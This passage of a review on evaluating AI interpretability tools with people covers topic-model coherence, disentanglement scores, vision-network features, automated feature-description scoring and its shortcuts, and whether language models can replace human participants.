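Both of those tools explained models of tabular data. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) observed eight practitioners working on language models. They were engineers, researchers and doctoral candidates with one to seven years in their roles. Each had about 30 minutes to examine a small model meant to summarise or simplify academic papers for students. Beekman built a toolkit for the purpose, with 17 metrics, several sets of test questions and three methods for scoring how much each input word contributed to the output.

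All eight combined several kinds of evidence, such as individual outputs, overall metrics and word scores, before drawing conclusions. Most started with a simple run on the default settings to see how the model behaved. They then described sensible plans for further work, such as changing the prompt, rerunning the model and comparing the results. None completed a full cycle during the session.

Six participants needed outside help to continue when they met an unfamiliar metric or chart. They looked up definitions, asked the facilitator or turned to another language model. Even when they knew what a metric measured, they often didn't know what a low score implied about the model or what to try next. Other obstacles were more mundane. One participant wanted to change the prompt and rerun the model on a single bad example, but the toolkit could only rerun the whole set.

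These details are useful for designing trials. If a trial of this toolkit had found no benefit, a reader might have blamed the word scores, when the real obstacle was that the toolkit had no button for running one example. Participants rated the toolkit as attractive overall but harder than average to learn, so a favourable rating again went with limited progress.

The study can't show whether the toolkit helped, because it had no comparison group working without it. Participants also had only 30 minutes with an unfamiliar prototype and no training, which would limit anyone's performance. Beekman both designed the toolkit and analysed the sessions, and acknowledged that this could have influenced the interpretation. The models contained no known fault, so nobody could check whether a diagnosis was right. For example, one participant looked at word scores, read the outputs and decided that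 the model was close to guessing at random. That may have been a good diagnosis or a confident mistake, like the one about income at 38.

Planting a fault would have settled this, but it would have made the study less realistic. Randomly assigning people to use either the toolkit or their own notebooks and spreadsheets would have shown whether the toolkit helped them make more progress. Neither change would have revealed why participants got stuck unless someone also watched them work. For a new tool, it seems right to follow the order Kaur and colleagues used. They first watched a few people to find out what goes wrong, then ran a larger randomised study to see which of those impressions held up.

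### How often anyone measured repair

Of these seven studies of AI models, only two measured repair. Schröppel recorded whether feedback led the model to a correct answer, which repairs one output but leaves the model unchanged. The concept-removal sessions measured whether a classifier improved after retraining, but they compared retraining methods and had no group that worked without explanations. In the other five, participants only judged an output, rated a model or proposed a diagnosis. None of the seven measured debugging utility, as Barez and colleagues define it, for a generative model.

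## Whether scores computed without people predict what people can do

Recruiting engineers and watching them debug a model can take months, while a program can score thousands of a model's internal features overnight. If a higher score reliably meant people would understand the model better, developers could skip most human experiments. Researchers have checked whether it does by scoring models that people have also worked with: image generators, vision networks, and models that sort documents into topics.

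### What a surrogate has to predict

In medicine, a surrogate is a measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A randomised trial then found that two of these drugs raised the death rate, even though they suppressed the irregular beats.

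An interpretability score can fail in the same way. Suppose methods A and B each describe three internal features of a model, and people use the descriptions to predict when each feature will respond.

| Method | Automated score | Correct predictions by people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 55% |
| A | 0.90 | 60% |
| A | 0.95 | 65% |
| B | 0.75 | 65% |
| B | 0.80 | 70% |
| B | 0.85 | 75% |

Within each method, features with higher scores are easier for people to understand. But method A has an average score of 0.9 and people succeed 60% of the time, while method B has an average score of 0.8 and people succeed 70% of the time. Across all six features, the correlation between score and success is −0.2. A developer who switched from B to A for its better score would make the features harder to understand. This could happen if A describes features with long lists of exact words, which a language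 model can apply easily but people can't remember.

The correlation within a method is still useful for choosing which of that method's features to show people. To choose between methods, developers need to know that a difference in score predicts a difference in human performance, which requires human experiments on several pairs of methods. One pair is weak evidence, because a useless score would rank the better method higher half the time. It would do so in five out of five independent pairs only 1 time in 32. Even if a score passed that test, the result might not hold for a new kind of method or a different group of users.

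### Disentanglement scores and the slider task

One disentanglement measure, the mutual information gap, is calculated separately for each factor behind the data, such as the size of a shape. For size, a program measures how much information each of the generator's variables carries about it, as a share of the total uncertainty about size, and subtracts the second-highest share from the highest. If the top two shares are 60% and 45%, the gap is 0.15. The final score is the average gap over all factors. Another measure, DCI, uses a predictor trained to recover the factors from the variables, and checks whether each variable helps predict only one factor. Both scores are 1 for a perfectly disentangled model.

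Ross and colleagues computed both scores for the generators in their slider experiment, in which people tried to match a target image or curve.

| Data and model | DCI | Information gap | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
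| Curves, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

For each dataset, both scores rank the three models in the same order as the human completion rates do. They are less reliable for judging how much easier one model is than another. The two variational autoencoders both have a DCI of 0.40, but people found the one for shapes almost as hard as the plain autoencoder and the one for curves about as easy as the ground truth. The think-aloud sessions suggest that the difference came from what the sliders controlled. In the curve model, one slider changed the slope and another moved the curve up and down. In the shape model, two sliders each moved the shape diagonally, so people had to combine them to move it straight across the screen.

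These results cover only three models per dataset, one of them perfect by construction. They show that disentanglement scores can separate very good models from very bad ones, but developers usually choose between models that are much closer in quality.

Nobody could compute either score for the handwritten digits because their true factors are unknown. Reconstruction error, which measures how accurately a model reproduces images it has not seen, doesn't require those factors, but developers who relied on it would have chosen the wrong model. Among the five-dimensional models with a measured error, the plain autoencoder had the lowest (15.5), but people matched only 38% of targets with it. They matched 73% with the model with digit labels, which had an error of 20.8.

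Disentanglement research made one useful prediction about the digits. Training a variational autoencoder to keep its dimensions independent raises disentanglement scores on artificial data, and people matched more digits with such a model than with an ordinary variational autoencoder (62% against 40%). This is the right kind of evidence for using the scores as a surrogate for human performance, because it tests whether a change in method that raises the scores also helps people. But it is a single comparison with 15 people per model.

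### Topic coherence

Topic models provide the longest record of what happens when a field replaces human tests with a score. These older generative models treat each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. If a topic's most probable words are "doctor", "medicine", "health" and "patient", a reader might name it "healthcare". Social scientists use these models to sort collections of documents too large to read.

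*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) recounts how developers first compared topic models by perplexity, the standard score for how well a model predicts text. In 2009, Chang and colleagues tested perplexity against people's judgments with a task called word intrusion. Participants see the top words of a topic plus one word from elsewhere, and try to find the intruder. In the list "painting, paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems", the intruder is "casualties". The intruder is easier to find when the topic's own words make sense together. Chang and colleagues found that models that predicted text better tended to have topics that people found less coherent.

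Developers then adopted automated coherence, which rates a topic by how often its top words occur near each other in a large reference collection. The usual version, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), gives each pair of words a value:

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a, b) is the share of short stretches of text that contain both words. If "doctor" and "patient" each appear in 1% of stretches and appear together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the score is 0.74. Unrelated words score 0, and words that occur only together score 1.

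In 2014, Lau and colleagues found that coherence scores agreed with human judgements, especially when averaged over all the topics in a model. Developers took this as a reason to stop testing on people. Hoyle and colleagues examined 40 later papers on neural topic models, all of which claimed that their models produced more coherent topics than earlier ones. None included a systematic human evaluation, and most didn't specify the reference collection needed to reproduce the score.

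Hoyle and colleagues tested whether automated coherence still predicted human results by comparing one classical model with two neural ones on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tried 164 settings for each model, kept the most coherent version, and asked online workers to find intruders and rate topics. In some cases, one model scored higher than another on automated coherence but not on the human tasks.

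They suggested that this is because neural topic models often use word representations that are mathematically close to the co-occurrence statistics behind the coherence score. Such a model can therefore produce high-scoring topics that don't help anyone understand the documents. Specialist words that rarely appear apart will score well whether or not the reader knows them. For example, the topic "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae" from a neural model scored 0.456, while "station, line, bridge, railway, trains" from a classical model scored 0.274.

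Neural models can also score higher than any model in the 2014 validation, so developers were relying on a correlation beyond the range where anyone had checked it. Developers who choose settings by maximising a score are likely to find settings that raise the score without helping readers.

### A more realistic test of topics

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test closer to how researchers use topic models. Annotators read seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic and wrote a name for it. They then rated how well seven other documents fitted that name, and ranked those documents. A topic does well if the annotators' ratings put the documents in the same order as the model does. At least four online workers assessed each of 48 topics, drawn from three models and two collections (Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills).

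The team also gave the same tasks to language models. They then ranked the topics by each method and compared the rankings with the human one, using Kendall's correlation. A value of 0 means that two rankings agree on half of all pairs of topics, which is what chance would produce, and 0.5 means that they agree on three-quarters. These are the results for the rating task:

| Source of the ranking | Wikipedia | US bills |
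|---|---|---|
| Automated coherence (NPMI) | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| Best language model | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| One human annotator, against the others | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Coherence had no useful relationship with what people could do. The best language models did about as well as a single person, but a different model was best on each collection, and the best was chosen after the results were known. Most correlations for individual language models were below 0.5, and the smallest model's ranking of Wikipedia topics had a correlation of −0.35 on the other task.

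The low human figures matter because no score can predict an annotator's ranking well if that annotator barely agrees with the rest about which topics for US bills are good. Averaging more people's judgments would give a more stable target and a fairer test of the scores.

The ranking of the three models is the most relevant result for the surrogate criterion. People did best with the topics from Mallet, a classical program about 20 years old, and worst with those from BERTopic, the newest of the three. The rankings by language models matched the human ranking on Wikipedia and came close on the bills. This is encouraging, but three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a random order would match one time in six.

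### Features in vision networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used human tests of image classifiers and found that a model's general ability does not predict how well people understand its parts. The networks' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people's understanding of individual units varied much less. People understood units in the newest designs at the time less well than those in GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. How closely a network's decisions resembled human ones did not predict interpretability either.

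*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) confirms this for more recent networks and identifies some better predictors. Participants did one of two tasks, either predicting where in a new image a feature would respond or describing what the feature represented. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people about features from six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from large collections. People understood the foundation models' features less well than those of same-sized networks trained on labelled images, and performance on standard benchmarks did not predict how well people did.

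People did better with networks whose features responded to small, concentrated areas of an image, and with networks whose broad categories matched human ones. A program can measure how concentrated a feature's activity is, so this measurement is a plausible substitute for testing people. But these results come from only six networks. With so few, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and anyone who tries several measurements has a good chance of finding one that fits by luck. A stronger test would use these measurements to rank new networks before people see them. None of the networks in either study generated images, so the results may not apply to models that do.

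### How a language model scores a feature

For language models, the most common scores come from automated interpretability. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record where a feature is most active. The feature may be a neuron or one found by a sparse autoencoder.
2. Show the strongest examples to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description such as "days of the week".
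3. Give a second language model, the scorer, the description and some new text, and test whether it can tell where the feature is active.

The third step has several versions. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. In detection, it picks out the passages where the feature is active. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.

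These are prediction tests, much like the one Boggust and colleagues gave to AI specialists, so they are better than asking whether a description sounds convincing. However, they have two limitations. The scorer is a language model, and what is easy for it to predict may not be easy for people. The test also concerns one internal feature, while users mostly want to predict or control the output. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that about 20% of the 65,536 features in a vision network scored above average on a different automated interpretability score but below average for steering.

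### Good scores without the description

A scorer might also do well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their descriptions. The active examples were 17-token passages, which the software had usually cropped so that the feature's strongest response fell on the ninth token. In the inactive examples, the marks were nearly always elsewhere.

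Chen wrote a rule that doesn't use the description and returns "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on active and inactive examples.) The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in inactive examples were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. Another rule, which only counts the marks, wherever they are, scored 0.969.

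OpenAI's simulation benchmark has a similar shortcut because it lists the passages with the strongest activity first. Predicting activity throughout the first five passages and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. Chen found the five-passage rule after looking at the data, so its advantage may be somewhat overstated.

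The language models showed little sign of using the position of the marks. In the few examples where this cue pointed to the wrong answer (16 per scorer), they rarely followed it. But a score of 0.838 looks like strong evidence for a description, even though a scorer could have done better without one.

Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can achieve without the description, and checking that the score drops sharply when the descriptions are shuffled between features. A shuffled description works like the placebo in a human trial. On ordinary text cut at random points, one commercial scorer achieved a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters achieved 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contain real information, though much less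 than the fuzzing scores suggest.

### How much the score depends on the test

Even a test without shortcuts may produce different results when repeated. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features from two language models while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer, or the wording of the description. They also compared three sparse autoencoder designs, since researchers often use these scores to decide which design is more interpretable.

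Together, the four procedural choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did, for every type of score and both models. Comparing four sources with one favors the four, but some choices accounted for more than the design on their own. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

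For most types of score, the ten highest-scoring features under two different random draws overlapped about as often as two random selections would. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was the only score that changed a lot when the researchers reworded a description without changing its meaning.

Some of the variation between text collections may be legitimate, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

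Averages over hundreds of features were steadier than scores for single features, so comparing designs can be more reliable than choosing individual features. But the comparisons depended on the type of score. The largest difference between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. A developer could therefore pick whichever score favoured a new design. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether the scores are repeatable, not whether they reflect what people understand. Scores need to be repeatable across samples of examples to predict human performance well, but repeatability may not be enough.

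### Descriptions in other languages

A description is usually scored on text similar to the text it was written from, so a good score doesn't show where the description stops applying. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text from one to the other letter by letter without changing the wording.

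Karne started with 300 sentences and selected features of Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model, that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Each feature's label described a topic or meaning, so the feature should have responded to the same content in any form. The table shows how often the features failed to respond in layer 53, one of the model's later layers.

| Version of the sentence | Features that failed to respond |
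|---|---|
| English, reworded | 7.3% |
| Russian | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 34.6% |

The average for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the figure for reworded English. Rewording the Serbian sentences changed the figures by 1 to 3 percentage points, so language and alphabet mattered much more than wording. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

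Features were included only if they responded to both English and Russian, which probably exaggerates the gap between these languages and Serbian but doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. Karne also checked each feature only at the last token of the sentence, so a feature that responded to "skier" and then stopped responding would count as a failure, and the absolute failure rates may also be too high. But someone who relied on the label to find every mention of athletes would miss more of them in Serbian, and a score based on English text would not reflect this.

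### An interpretability claim based on a score

Developers also use automated scores to argue that a whole model is interpretable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. In each layer of their main model, only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons can pass on a signal for a given token. This pushes each neuron to specialise, for example in loud noises or in the moral at the end of a story.

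GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, described 100 randomly chosen neurons and then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse transformer | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Ordinary transformer of equal width | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Ordinary transformer with equal prediction error | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

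This evidence is stronger than many claims based on such scores. The test is a form of detection, the most stable type in the comparison by van der Ben and colleagues. The same procedure produced all three scores, and the difference of 0.2 between the models of equal width is far larger than the uncertainty from sampling neurons. But the confidence intervals don't account for variation from using a different explainer, a different draw of examples or a second training run. Repeating the test with those changes, and with shuffled descriptions, would show how much of the difference remains.

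Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier findings that the score agrees closely with human assessments of neurons. They also inspected 20 neurons and found that each responded to a specific concept. Agreement on individual neurons is like the correlation within methods A and B, and it doesn't establish that people would understand the sparse model better than the ordinary one. A person may have a clear description of each neuron and still be unable to work out what eight of them in each of five layers will do together.

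An example from the sparse-model paper could be turned into an experiment with people. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability, and strongly suppressing one linked to hunger makes "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Some participants could read the descriptions of two of these neurons and predict which one, if suppressed, would reduce the probability of "eat" more. Others would do the same task with neurons from the ordinary model. If people did clearly better with the sparse model, the result would support both the paper's claim and the use of its score as a surrogate for human tests of this kind of change.

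### Language models in place of participants

A language model that can score a description may also be able to take a participant's place in a trial, which would make large trials almost free. In *ProxAnn*, the language models came close to replacing one annotator. For individual documents, the probability that GPT-4o-mini was at least as good as a randomly chosen human annotator ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, depending on the task and the collection. Far more capable models have appeared since and may agree with people more closely.

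Hoyle and colleagues point out that their method replaces only one person, while disagreement between several people is often the clearest sign of a bad topic. They also suspect that language models sometimes gave Wikipedia topics narrower names than people did because the models contain more information about the subjects than those people had. The annotators were online workers, not researchers studying the documents, so a language model's agreement with them doesn't show that it can replace an expert.

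*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) found weaker agreement. Its program looks for written objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity", that explain what a language model learned from a reward during training. To decide whether people could understand an objective, the program has other language models score responses using the written description. Fifteen online participants then made 400 judgements of the same kind. Their scores correlated with the models' scores at 0.497, so the models' scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in human scores (0.497²).

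Whether 0.497 is a poor result depends on how well the participants agreed with one another, since no model can predict random differences between people. Chen and colleagues say the automated check only partly captures interpretability, which seems fair. The comparison also concerned responses and written objectives, so it isn't direct evidence about descriptions of internal features.

In a separate experiment, 20 people looked at example responses and chose which of four objectives the examples illustrated. They were right 39.9% of the time when the program had selected the examples and 25.5% of the time when the examples were random, where guessing would give 25%. The wrong options were deliberately plausible, but the result suggests that people may struggle to recognise an objective even when its description is easy to read, a problem that rating the description alone would not reveal.

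A trial measures how much an explanation helps people, and a language model could agree with them on most answers but still improve by a different amount. In the earlier protein chart example, biochemists improved from 70% to 78% and students from 50% to 66%. A language model that knows a lot of biochemistry might improve only from 94% to 95%, and a developer would conclude that the chart is nearly useless. Or it might read the weights of all 718 concepts in a few seconds and benefit much more than any engineer could. Developers could tell it to behave like a student, but they would still need data from students to know whether it did so accurately.

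Running the same language model a thousand times also does not produce a thousand independent participants. If the model misreads negative weights, it may do so in nearly every run. The confidence interval would be very narrow, but it would describe one model's behavior rather than the variation among people.

To validate simulated participants, researchers would have to run the same trial on people and on language models, with several explanations and a control group that sees none. They would then compare how much each explanation helped in the two trials. If the explanations ranked in the same order and helped by roughly the same amount in both, developers could use language models in place of people to test similar explanations for similar users. The *ProxAnn* ranking of three topic models is a small step towards such a test.

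### Screening before a trial

A score that is too weak to replace a trial with people can still narrow down which designs to test. Suppose a team has 40 ways of presenting a model's concepts and can afford to test ten on people. If the score correlates with human success rates at 0.5, the ten designs with the highest scores should have an average success rate about 0.64 standard deviations above the average for all 40. If success rates vary across designs with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, that is a gain of about 5 points, compared with about 10 if the team knew the best ten in advance.

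This calculation depends on the correlation across designs. In the example of methods A and B, choosing by score would eliminate the better method, so the team needs some human data before relying on the score. A pilot could test a few designs with high scores and a few with low ones. The main trial should also include some designs chosen at random from those rejected because of their scores. If people do as well with those as with the selected designs, the team should stop using the score.

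Scores are also useful for catching obvious failures. If a description scores no better than a shuffled one, the developer can rewrite it before anyone tries to use it. Madsen and colleagues used an automated score this way to find that one training method for Steerling left concepts poorly matched to their names. The score only has to detect large faults within one kind of model here, which is much easier than predicting which of two good models people will understand better.

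Developers should avoid training a model, or tuning its descriptions, to maximise the score they use for screening. Topic models scored higher on an automated measure of coherence without becoming clearly easier for people to understand. A developer who has already optimised one score can screen with a different type of score, on a different text collection, and keep some features out of tuning for the human trial.
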